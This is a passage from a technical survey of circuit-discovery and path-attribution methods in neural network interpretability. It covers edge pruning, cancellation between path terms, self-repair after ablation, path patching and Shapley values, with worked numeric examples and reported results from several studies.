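$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u')^\top\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}.$$

Here $x_u$ is the source's output on the original prompt, $x_u'$ its output on the altered prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ the measure of performance. The derivative is taken at the target's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for every edge.

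Edge attribution patching fails when removing either of two edges alone has no effect but removing both does. Suppose the output is $\min(1, u + v)$ and two edges supply $u = 1$ and $v = 1$. Both derivatives are zero, so edge attribution patching would drop both edges and the output would fall to 0. ACDC would remove whichever edge it tested first and keep the other, because removing it too would change the output. A third method, edge pruning, learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every edge by gradient descent. It would detect the drop in output because it adjusts all the multipliers together.

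Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, use the fast method, edge attribution patching, with a very low threshold to discard clearly unimportant edges, then run the careful method, edge pruning, on the rest. They tested this combination and each method alone on GPT-2, using the task of choosing the correct one of two names, and removed about 94 percent of the edges each time. They measured accuracy against the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand.

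| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference between the names | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

At this level of pruning, edge attribution patching removed some of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, while the hybrid kept them all. Gu and colleagues explain that these heads get low scores individually because their effect depends on acting together with other heads. The comparison covers one task on one small model, and the hybrid saves a little under half of edge pruning's running time, so the main argument for the hybrid is that it kept those four heads.

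Two other methods look for small subgraphs. Information Flow Routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) extracts the most important edges separately for each prediction. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) search for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates the full output. They found that a small subgraph, mostly from early layers, was enough to reconstruct the top of the next-token distribution.

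### Four circuits in a two-layer transformer

In a small enough model, one can test every edge and then check the resulting circuit as a whole. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* does this for a two-layer transformer with one attention head and one MLP per layer. The model receives a sequence of states from a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and predicts the next state. Its training sequences come from a fixed set of $K$ chains with ten states each.

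With the embedded state and the readout, the graph has six nodes and $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$ edges. The researchers then gave the queries and keys of each attention layer their own nodes and split the second layer's output into three terms by source, which brought the total to 23 edges. They replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. Edges with a normalized effect above 0.25 formed a first version of each circuit.

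Depending on $K$ and the length of training, the model learns one of four algorithms, and the researchers found a sparse circuit for each.

| What the model uses to predict | Main route |
|---|---|
| How often each state has occurred | attention 1, MLP 1, output |
| What followed earlier occurrences of the current state | attention 1, MLP 1, attention 2, MLP 2, output |
| The training chain that best fits the state frequencies | attention 1, MLP 1, MLP 2, output |
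| The training chain that best fits the transitions | attention 1, MLP 1, attention 2, MLP 2, output, plus an edge from MLP 1 to MLP 2 |

The second and fourth circuits look nearly the same in this table, although the second generalizes to new chains and the fourth recalls memorized ones. The finer graph shows that in the second circuit, MLP 1 also supplies the queries and keys of attention 2, which uses them to find earlier occurrences of the current state. In the fourth, attention 2 averages over the whole sequence, and the average identifies the chain.

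The researchers then removed all the omitted edges at once and tried adding or deleting single edges. The first circuit needed no correction, but the other three each gained or lost at least one edge, so effects measured one edge at a time had been a good but insufficient guide. The memorizing circuits were sparse in a model trained on 32 chains, but with 64 or 128 chains, the fourth circuit needed many more edges to recover the model's performance.

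### When one route predicts better than the sum

*RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) studies which tokens in a prompt an answer depends on, and argues that summing over all paths can be misleading. In its graph, each node is a token position after some layer. The weight of an edge is half the attention between two positions, averaged over heads, plus one half if the two positions are the same. Attention rollout, a standard method, multiplies the weights along each path from a token to the answer, then adds up the products for all such paths.

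Early tokens have far more routes to the answer position than later ones. In a model with 28 layers, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes, and a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$. This is a problem for rollout, which would rank tokens purely by their number of routes if all edges had the same weight.

RIFT scores a token by its single best route. It treats each edge as a resistor with a resistance of one over its weight, finds the route with the lowest total resistance, and uses the inverse of that total as the score. One edge with a low weight is enough to give a route a low score, since a weight of 0.01 adds 100 to the total. A search backwards from the last layer finds the best route for every token in a few milliseconds.

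To test the scores, Jin and colleagues replaced tokens at random and recorded how the model's preference for its answer changed. On 576 prompts and four models with up to 4 billion parameters, RIFT's average rank correlation with these changes was between 0.52 and 0.68, depending on the dataset. None of the three standard scores they compared it with exceeded 0.37. For comparison, the changes caused by two different replacements of the same token correlated at 0.59 to 0.71. Attention flow, the maximum-flow method of Abnar and Zuidema, ranked the tokens exactly in the order they appeared, from first to last, in 383 of 384 prompts with Qwen3 models.

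This is strong evidence against rollout and attention flow for finding the source of an answer, but not against path expansions. Rollout adds up attention weights, which are all positive, and leaves out the effect of the OV matrices. The exact sum over path terms includes those matrices and keeps the signs, so thousands of weak terms can largely cancel. The tasks also suit a single-route score, because every answer was one letter or one word that the model had to retrieve from the prompt. In at least 94 percent of prompts, the best route from the token with the answer moved between positions only once.

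The result is more worrying for the influence scores of attribution graphs, which also add up positive, normalized weights over all paths. A feature with many weak paths to the logit could rank too high for the same reason. The scores' correlation of 0.72 with ablation effects suggests that the problem is milder in those graphs, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of score on the same graph.

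### Which edges act together

As in the earlier example of heads A, B, C and D, a list of important edges does not determine how those edges join into paths. Suppose A and B each supply one entry of a two-number vector to a component H, and both entries are 1. C and D each pass one of the numbers to the output, which adds them to get 2.

| | C uses A's number, D uses B's | C uses B's number, D uses A's |
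|---|---|---|
| Cut A to H | output falls to 1 | output falls to 1 |
| Cut B to H | output falls to 1 | output falls to 1 |
| Cut H to C | output falls to 1 | output falls to 1 |
| Cut H to D | output falls to 1 | output falls to 1 |
| Cut A to H and H to C | output falls to 1 | output falls to 0 |

All four edges have the same score in both networks, but the networks contain different paths. Cutting two edges at once distinguishes them, because in the first network both cuts remove the same path.

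The ambiguity disappears if H is a single feature with one number as its activation. A's and B's contributions to that number then affect C and D in the same proportion, and the strength of each path is the product of its edge weights. Attribution graphs have this advantage over graphs of heads and MLPs as long as the patterns and gates stay frozen. For graphs of heads, one would have to test edges in combination. The 28,512 edges between GPT-2's heads form about 406 million pairs, and testing pairs would not cover a whole path through four heads, which has three edges between heads.

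## Cancellation and interference between path terms

In the earlier example with one number per layer, each of 12 layers added half of the stream back to it, and the path terms added up to 129.7. Suppose that each layer subtracts half instead. The stream then halves at every layer, so the model multiplies its input by

$$(1-0.5)^{12} = \sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{12}{k}(-0.5)^k \approx 0.00024.$$

The terms have the same sizes as before, but those of odd order are now negative.

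| Order | Term | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −6 | −5 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | −27.5 | −16 |
| 4 | 30.9 | 14.9 |
| 5 | −24.8 | −9.8 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 4.6 |
| 7 | −6.2 | −1.6 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| 9 | −0.43 | −0.059 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.0059 |
| 11 | −0.0059 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.00024 | 0.00024 |

The sum is exact, but its largest term is about 127,000 times the output, and the partial sums change sign.

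### Gross and net contribution

The net contribution of a set of terms is their sum, and the gross contribution is the sum of their absolute values, which is still 129.7 here. The ratio of the gross contribution to the absolute value of the net contribution, $\kappa$, measures how much the terms cancel. It is 1 when all terms have the same sign, and $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ in this example.

This ratio limits the damage that pruning can do. If we drop terms that make up a share $\delta$ of the gross contribution, then

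$$\frac{|\text{error}|}{|\text{net}|} \le \delta\,\kappa.$$

With $\kappa = 6$, dropping 1 percent of the gross contribution changes the result by at most 6 percent. In the example, the 12 paths of order 11 make up 0.0045 percent of the gross contribution, but without them the output would be 0.0061, which is 25 times the true value. A rule that kept the largest orders until they covered 99.99 percent of the gross contribution would drop orders 11 and 12, and the result would be 24 times the true value.

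The gross contribution depends on how we divide the computation. Splitting a term can raise it but never lower it. Writing 1 as 1,001 − 1,000 raises it from 1 to 2,001. A large ratio may therefore come from dividing a simple computation in an unhelpful way. Twelve factors of 0.5, for example, completely describe this model without any cancellation.

### Cancelling paths in image networks

Liu and colleagues used their path contributions to measure cancellation in a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They examined a first-layer neuron that is often active but whose activation correlates little with its contribution. This neuron consistently lowers the logit for 3 on images of other digits, but its net contribution to that logit is close to zero on images of 3.

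The neuron has 16,384 paths to each output, and its net effect could be small because the paths are weak or because they cancel. On images of 3, the positive and negative totals almost cancelled, though they were about as large as in cases where the neuron had a strong net effect, such as raising the logit for 9 or lowering the logit for 8. Some second-layer neurons also had a small net effect because strong paths through them cancelled, while others had only weak paths.

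The researchers then examined every first-layer neuron for all 100 combinations of image class and output. In the 12,400 cases where the neuron contributed, they divided its contribution first among its 128 edges to the next layer and then among its 16,384 paths. The ratio of gross to net contribution was roughly three times as large for paths as for edges. Networks trained from three random seeds gave nearly the same distribution.

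An edge's contribution is the sum of 128 path contributions, so the ratio can't fall when we move from edges to paths, and the finding is how much it rises. The measured rise may be an underestimate, because the researchers averaged each path over a class of images before separating positive from negative contributions. A path that raises the logit on some images and lowers it on others therefore adds little to either total.

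The positive and negative paths each have a large effect on the output, but these effects normally cancel. When the researchers replaced the values of all the positive paths with those from a black image, the output changed by almost exactly the total positive contribution. Replacing the negative paths' values in the same way changed the output by almost exactly the total negative contribution.

Liu and colleagues also studied pairs of attention heads in a vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Between two chosen layers, a path can go through one of 12 heads in each layer or bypass the heads through the residual stream, which gives four groups of paths. For images of pill bottles, mailbags, tape players and convertibles, the paths through a head in both layer 1 and layer 5 had positive and negative parts of similar size, so their net contribution was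 small. Most of the output came from paths that bypassed the heads of layer 1.

The pattern varied with the layers, and for layers 1 and 10 nearly the whole output bypassed the heads of both. The dominant combinations of head pairs changed sign between images of the same class, so averaging over a class would hide some of the interaction. The researchers don't claim to know what these pairs compute. For convertibles, the numerical integration differed from the total change in output by 1.1 percent, so a very small net contribution in that class is hard to tell from zero.

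### Heads and layers that remove earlier outputs

In language models, terms can cancel because a later component removes what an earlier one added to the stream. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of this. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a four-layer model with a residual stream of width 512. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ remains in a later stream vector $a$ with the ratio

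$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

For one first-layer head, this ratio was close to 1 until the third layer, where attention reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote vectors opposing the first-layer head's output, and together they typically removed 91 percent of it. When the researchers subtracted that output from the value inputs of these six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. In the path expansion, six virtual-head terms mostly cancel the first-layer head's term of order one.

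Measuring only a head's direct contribution to the logits misses this cancellation. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and the first-layer head's direct contribution favours "bottom" over "top". But that contribution stayed the same when the researchers fed the head unrelated text, so it didn't depend on the sentence. The same replacement strongly affected other heads with large direct contributions. Over many predictions, the six erasing heads removed an average of 61 percent of the first-layer head's apparent contribution to the difference between the top two logits.

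That example covers one head in one small model, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a broader pattern in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, which compared the outputs of whole layers over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the outputs of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 in the first two thirds of the model. If two vectors of equal length have this similarity, the second cancels a fifth of the first along the first's direction. Random vectors in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have similarities of only about 0.016 in size. The outputs of layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

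The average combines two opposite effects. Patrawala and colleagues linearized a layer and found that it removes some directions of the previous layer's output almost completely and strengthens others by about half. When they doubled the previous layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the opposition isn't a coincidence. They suggest, but haven't tested, that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer uses the context to remove the wrong ones.

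The pattern was absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Much circuit research uses GPT-2, so it may underestimate how much adjacent layers cancel in other models.

GPT-2 has "negative heads", which lower the logit of a token the model is about to predict. *Copy Suppression* (2023) offers several conjectures about why training produces them. Early heads may copy words from the text too readily, and negative heads may correct this. Another possible cause is the direct path. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so $W_U = W_E^\top$, and the direct path adds $\|e\|^2$ to the logit of the current token, where $e$ is its embedding. This term always raises the logit, which is unhelpful because words rarely follow themselves, and a head that lowered the logit would cancel it. The strongest negative heads the researchers found were all in models with a shared matrix. But models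 with separate matrices also have negative heads, so the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation.

### Compensation after ablation

Cancellation between terms is easy to confuse with another effect, in which later layers change their output after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this second effect in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the layer's own contribution to the logit, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when one replaces the layer's output and reruns everything after it. The difference between the two is the indirect effect, which passes through later layers.

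On 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was usually smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. At middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

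An earlier explanation was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards backups. This model was trained without dropout, so something else must be responsible.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to distinguish erasure from compensation. Its output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ normally equals the input $u$ and $f$ is the response of a later component.

| | Intact model | After setting x to 0 |
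|---|---|---|
| Erasure | $u + (-u) = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| Compensation | $u + 0 = u$ | $0 + u = u$ |

Ablating $x$ has no effect in either case, but the terms of the intact model cancel only in the first row. A path expansion of a normal run can therefore reveal erasure but not compensation. Compensation appears only after an intervention to which the later components can respond. Both occurred in the Chinchilla model, and by layer 23 of 32 almost all of the response came from the MLPs.

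Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation on ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of the data that trained one of them. Many heads in later layers showed partial compensation. The amount varied so much from token to token that no simple rule, such as a fixed percentage, fit the data. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose above its value before the ablation.

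Part of the compensation needs no later head or MLP at all. Let $S$ be the scale by which the final normalization divides the stream, and $S'$ its value after the ablation. If only the final stream changes, the change in a logit $\ell$ is

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d,$$

where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and the scale shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2 percent change in scale makes up for more than half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for possibly 30 percent of the compensation. The rest comes from later components, including a few MLP neurons that erase less after the ablation. Which neurons do this varies from prompt to prompt.

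### False negatives in attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the total effect of replacing a component's output without rerunning the model. Like the version for edges, it multiplies the change in that output by a derivative. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) shows that the method can miss important components when their direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

Suppose replacing a component has a direct effect of −10 and an indirect effect of 9.5, for a total of −0.5. The derivative-based estimate matches the direct effect but overestimates the indirect effect by 5 percent, because the later layers are nonlinear. The estimated total is $-10 + 9.975 = -0.025$. The 5 percent error in one term makes the total 20 times too small in magnitude, and the component falls far down the ranking.

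The proposed correction, GradDrop, uses the fact that the derivative is a sum over paths. Setting the derivative to zero at one layer's output removes every path through that layer. GradDrop does this for each of the $L$ layers in turn and adds up the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It then divides by $L-1$ rather than $L$, because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

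If the component in our example is in the first of 12 layers and its indirect effect passes only through the third, dropping the third layer gives an estimate of 10 in absolute value. Dropping any of the other ten later layers gives 0.025. Averaging over the 11 later layers gives a final score of $(10 + 10 \times 0.025)/11 \approx 0.93$. This is a poor estimate of the true effect, 0.5, but it is large enough for the component to reach the next stage, where researchers measure the effects of the top-ranked components exactly.

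GradDrop is one of two changes in the improved method, AtP\*. The other recomputes the softmax when a query or key changes, because the derivative poorly approximates the effect of the change when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. In the example they show for attention components, recomputing the softmax produced most of the improvement. For MLP neurons, GradDrop corrected the worst false negatives on a prompt about Barcelona and Spain.

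Some evidence suggests that cancellation caused these errors. For two of the three neurons that GradDrop helped most, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, whereas the median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The third had no direct effect, so only cancellation among its indirect paths could explain its error.

GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer. It helps less when researchers average scores over many prompts, because cancellations that depend on the exact prompt then matter less. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that setting. AtP\* aims to reproduce the result of an ablation, so it can still give a low score to a component with a large direct effect if other components compensate for the ablation.

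### Terms that depend on an arbitrary constant

Some cancellation comes only from where one chooses to put a constant. The weights in each row of an attention pattern add up to 1. If $v_j = W_{OV}\,x_j$ is the vector that a head moves from position $j$, then for any vector $c$

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j = c + \sum_j A_{ij}\,(v_j - c).$$

Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, we can subtract the same vector from each source's vector and add it back as a bias without changing the head's output. Suppose a head gives equal weight to two sources whose vectors would add 3 and 1 to some logit at full weight. Their weighted terms are 1.5 and 0.5, which add 2 to the logit. If we subtract a vector that would add 2 to the logit from each source's vector, the weighted terms become 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel, and the bias adds the 2 instead.

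| Constant moved to the bias | First source | Second source | Bias | Gross contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | −3.5 | −4.5 | 10 | 18 |

The head adds 2 to the logit in every row, but the constant determines whether the second source raises the logit, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Only the difference between the two vectors, 3 − 1 = 2, is the same in all three rows.

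We can also move constants between components. If we add $c$ to the output of one head at every position and subtract it from the output of another head in the same layer, the model computes the same function. But this can make the gross contribution as large as we like, and it changes the effect of zeroing either head. The first-layer head that Janiak and colleagues studied may partly be an example, since its contribution to some logits hardly depended on the text. We could treat the constant part of its output and the part of the erasing heads' output that removes it as biases that cancel.

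Adding the same constant to every logit also leaves the output probabilities unchanged, so McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda both subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before taking any measurements.

A sensible way to handle constants inside the network is to measure each term relative to its average over typical texts, as mean ablation does. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by computing contributions from products of derivatives. A constant has a derivative of zero, so the cancellation they measured doesn't come from such constants.

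### Kernels between pairs of paths

*Dissecting the Interplay of Attention Paths in a Statistical Mechanics Theory* explains why a network might learn paths that cancel. It analyzes a simplified transformer with $L$ attention layers of $H$ heads, without MLPs or a residual stream. The attention patterns depend only on the original input, and the query and key weights are fixed. Each of the $H^L$ paths applies its attention patterns to the input to get a vector $\xi^\pi(x)$, then multiplies that vector by learned weights $V^\pi$.

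For networks that fit their training data, the theory gives the average prediction on a new example. It is a weighted combination of the training labels, and the weights depend on how similar the new example is to each training example. A function called a kernel measures this similarity:

$$K(x, x') = \frac{1}{H^L}\sum_{\pi,\,\pi'} U^{\pi\pi'}\; \frac{\xi^\pi(x)^\top \xi^{\pi'}(x')}{N_0}.$$

The last factor compares the vector that path $\pi$ gathers from one input with the vector that path $\pi'$ gathers from another, where both vectors have length $N_0$. $U^{\pi\pi'}$ is proportional to the average dot product of the two paths' learned weights. A path's role is therefore described by a row of numbers, one for each path it can combine with.

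In extremely wide networks, $U$ is the identity matrix, so all paths have equal weight and no two interact. When the width is comparable to the number of training examples, $U$ adapts to the task and can have negative entries for pairs of different paths.

The researchers built a small example with two layers of two heads each, giving four paths. The task was to distinguish sequences that often switch between two hidden states from sequences that rarely do. One path reached about 94 percent accuracy on its own, while each of the other three did no better than guessing. Two of these three made the network worse, and narrow networks learned to suppress them. The third raised accuracy when combined with the good path, and its learned weights were strongly anticorrelated with the good path's. This benefit was clearer with noisier data.

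A path that predicts nothing by itself can still improve the output by cancelling noise in another path. Suppose one path carries a signal of 1 or −1 plus noise that is equally likely to be −1.5, 0 or 1.5. The sign of the total matches the signal two times out of three. A second path carries only the same noise. Subtracting it from the first leaves just the signal, so the sign is always right.

Testing paths one at a time, as Dong and colleagues did with paths of different lengths, would lead us to reject the second path. Scoring that path by its contribution wouldn't explain its role either, because the contribution is unrelated to the correct answer. The theory leaves out how a network learns its attention patterns, which limits what we can conclude from it about full transformers. But when the researchers trained all the weights of a similar network by gradient descent on an image task,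 the estimated $U$ had the signs and overall structure that the theory predicted.

### When cancellation is the mechanism

Cancellation can make a path expansion hard to read, but one argument for looking for cancelling terms is that many computations work by subtraction. Liu and colleagues give the example of the retina, where cells respond to edges because inhibition cancels excitation wherever the light is uniform. Suppose one path adds the brightness at a point and another subtracts the average brightness around it. A uniform brightness of 10 gives $10 - 10 = 0$. If the point is next to an edge and half its surroundings have a brightness of 0, the result is $10 - 5 = 5$. The paths cancel completely on most of the image, and without this cancellation the cell would respond everywhere.

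Liu and colleagues measured this type of cancellation in a network that predicts the responses of 36 cells in a mouse retina to films of natural scenes. The network has two hidden layers of 16 channels each, which gives 256 paths to each cell. With the average image as the baseline, the gross contribution was typically 6.2 times the net, with a range from 2.7 to 12.8, and negative paths supplied 45 percent of the gross. The typical ratio was 8.2 with a gray baseline and 6.4 with a black one.

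For one cell the researchers examined closely, the strongest negative paths became active just as the positive ones peaked, which suggests that inhibition sharpens the timing of the response. This is stronger evidence about the network than about the retina, because the network's predictions had a median correlation of only 0.42 with the recorded responses, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings.

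These cases differ from an arbitrary constant in how the terms vary across inputs. We can add two terms together without losing anything about the output if they cancel on every input, as a constant and its negative do. But when they cancel only on some inputs, their difference carries information, and an account of the model needs both. This happens in the two-head model that Adhikari trained on names, where the heads cancel only on the wrong name. The changing signs suggest that the head pairs in the vision transformer do something similar, but nobody has shown what.

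Grouping paths can make the sum easier to interpret if the groups reflect the computation. Liu and colleagues looked for combinations of the 256 retinal paths that rise and fall together over time. Four such combinations accounted for 88 percent of the variation in path contributions to the cell they examined, and for a median of 82 percent across all 36 cells. Each combination contained both positive and negative paths. Grouping by sign would instead reduce the paths to two large numbers without explaining the computation. Cells that respond to increases in light tended to have similar main combinations, as did cells that respond to decreases. The average similarity within a type was only 0.35, but this was about twice the similarity between types.

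The right grouping also depends on the question. Combining the first-layer head's term with the six virtual-head terms that remove it makes sense when explaining the logits of the four-layer language model, since only about a tenth of the head's output remains. The same grouping would be a mistake when explaining what the second layer does, because the head's output is still fully present in the stream there, and the second layer can use it before the third removes it.

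## Testing whether a path account is faithful

Researchers can make three claims about a path account of a model. The first is that it is complete, meaning that its terms add up to the output. The second is that it is sufficient, meaning that the terms it keeps reproduce the model's behaviour when the other terms carry no information about the input. The third and most demanding claim is that changing a path changes the model's behaviour as the account predicts.

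An account can be complete and sufficient and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly. Take again the function $\min(1, u+v)$, where two paths supply $u = 1$ and $v = 1$. With a baseline of zero, each path contributes 0.5, and the contributions add up to the output of 1. Keeping only $u$ also gives 1, so $u$ is sufficient. Based on the contributions, setting $u$ to zero should lower the output to 0.5. If $u$ were the whole mechanism, the output would fall to 0. It actually stays at 1, because $v$ alone is enough to produce it.

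In *Through the Looking Glass*, Mark Oskin measured this gap in a language model with GPT-2's architecture. Oskin wrote each logit as an exact sum over single neurons and attention channels, where a channel is one of the 64 coordinates of a head's value vector. Removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest contributions lowered the logit by only 42 to 50 percent of their combined contribution, because the remaining components recomputed their outputs and offset the rest.

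The choice of measurement can also mislead, because a removal changes the final normalization scale and therefore every logit. Oskin recommends measuring the margin between the predicted token's logit and the highest logit among the other tokens. In the released GPT-2, the raw logit and the margin typically gave conflicting results in 39 percent of cases about whether a removal had helped or hurt the prediction.

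### Path patching, step by step

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) and used it to find a 26-head circuit. To measure a head's direct effect on a later component, they replace the head's output with its value on an altered prompt and hold every other head at its original output. They save what the later component then computes, insert that value in a final run, and record the change in the logits. Holding the other heads fixed blocks every path to the later component that passes through one of them.

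Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of complete paths. Take a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the running sum. The method has four steps:

1. Copy every component that feeds several later ones, so that each of those has its own copy. The network becomes a tree in which every path starts at its own copy of the input: $y = x_0 + f_0(x_1) + f_1\big(x_2 + f_0(x_3)\big)$.
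2. Feed a different input to the paths that the account treats as unimportant, and the original input to the rest.
3. Run the tree with all its functions unchanged.
4. Compare the output with the original.

Suppose $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(x) = x^2$, the original input is 1 and the other input is 0. The original output is $1 + 2 + 3^2 = 12$. To patch the path through both layers, we set only $x_3$ to 0. The output becomes $1 + 2 + 1^2 = 4$, so the path's effect is 8. This works for nonlinear layers too, like the tree that Joseph Miller described.

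When several paths are unimportant according to an account, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give them all the same replacement input. Sharing the input matters when paths cancel. If a direct path carries $x$ and a layer adds $-x$, replacing both inputs with 5 still gives $5 - 5 = 0$. Using 5 for the direct path and 2 for the layer would give 3, and a pair of paths with no joint effect would look important.

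### What the first experiments found

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested accounts of two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They scored each account by the proportion of the heads' effect that it explained:

$$1 - \frac{\text{average change in loss under the account}}{\text{average change when every path through the heads is patched}}.$$

The evaluation averaged the absolute value of the change in loss at each token. With signed changes, an account that raised the loss on some tokens and lowered it on others could have scored well because its errors cancelled.

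Their simplest account was the standard one, in which only the keys depend on a first-layer head, the previous-token head.

| Account | Values only | Queries only | Keys only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Adds what first-layer heads say about the current token | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Adds matching of up to three recent tokens | | | | 55.2% |
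| Adds copying of tokens that tend to recur | | | | 73.5% |

The first addition helped because many first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so their outputs carry a transformed copy of the current token. The last addition came from noticing that the patched model did badly on names that had appeared earlier in the text, even where no sequence repeated. Besides completing repeated sequences, one of the two heads seems to attend to words that are generally likely to recur.

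An account that keeps every path scores 100 percent by definition, so a rising score alone is weak evidence that the added paths are the right ones. Comparing how much each addition raises the score is more informative. Adding information about the current token raised the score a lot for queries and values but barely for keys, which led the researchers to look for longer matches.

### The choice of replacement value

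The same paper shows how the choice of replacement input changes what the test measures. The researchers gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The organization estimates that 30-", which it usually continues with another number. They then replaced a head's output with its output either on a prompt containing a different number or on the original prompt with random noise added to the number's embedding.

| Heads replaced | Probability of a number, using another number | Probability of a number, using noise |
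|---|---|---|
| none | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| one head in the sixth layer | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| one head in the seventh layer | 88.3% | 83.9% |
| all heads | 88.1% | 26.9% |

Substituting another number removes the head's information about which number came before. Substituting noise can also remove the information that there was a number at all. Each result is correct for its own intervention. The two heads in the table seem to carry only the second kind of information, so they look important when noise is substituted and unimportant when another number is.

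Oskin compared the usual replacements: zero, an average, and the value on another input. The results differed by at most seven percentage points when testing whether removing the top components changed the prediction, but severalfold when testing whether a few kept components could produce the prediction alone. The larger difference is expected, because in the second test nearly everything at the position is a replacement value.

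### Path contribution, patching and Shapley values

A path's effect also depends on the values carried by the other paths. In the network with $f_1(x) = x^2$, patching $x_3$ lowers the output by 8, from 12 to 4. If $x_2$ is already patched, patching $x_3$ lowers the output by only 4, from $1 + 2 + 2^2 = 7$ to 3.

Liu and colleagues compared patching with path contributions in their earlier example, $d = a + b - c$ with $c = ab$, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. With a replacement input of zero, the effects are:

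| Path | Patching it alone | Patching it when all others are patched | Shapley value | Path contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a \to d$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $a \to c \to d$ | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $b \to c \to d$ | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| $b \to d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1. Patching paths one at a time counts the product twice, because removing either path through $c$ removes the whole product. Patching a path when all the others are patched never counts the product. The Shapley value, from game theory, is a path's average effect over all contexts, weighted so that every possible number of patched paths counts equally. The paths' Shapley values always add up to the output, and here they equal the path contributions.

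In a linear network, a path's effect does not depend on the other paths, so patching, Shapley values and path contributions all agree. Liu and colleagues note that path contributions and Shapley values also agree whenever the output is linear in each path's copy of the input separately, for example when it is the product of those copies. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose two paths deliver 2 and 1 to a unit that cubes their sum, giving 27. The path delivering 2 adds 8 when alone and 26 when the other is present, so its Shapley value is the average, 17, while its path contribution is 18.

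Shapley values take too much computation for most networks because each of $k$ paths has $2^{k-1}$ contexts. Liu and colleagues therefore sampled 3,001 contexts for the 100 strongest paths from one first-layer neuron in their digit classifier. In each context, they set a random selection of the layer's other 127 neurons to their baseline values. The path contributions stayed close to the patching effects, with differences much smaller than many of the variations between contexts. However, none of these contexts patched other paths from the same neuron, so the check doesn't cover interactions among that neuron's paths.

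Even an exact average of a path's effects may fail to predict the result of an intervention. In the table, the path $a \to c \to d$ has an effect of −2 or 0 depending on the context, but never the average of −1.

### Searching for sufficient sets

In the experiment with numbers, keeping two of GPT-2's 144 heads explained 72.8 percent of the effect, and keeping eight explained 98.0 percent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn against treating such results as complete lists of the components involved. If a model takes a majority vote among identical components, an account that includes only a majority of them reproduces the output perfectly but omits the rest.

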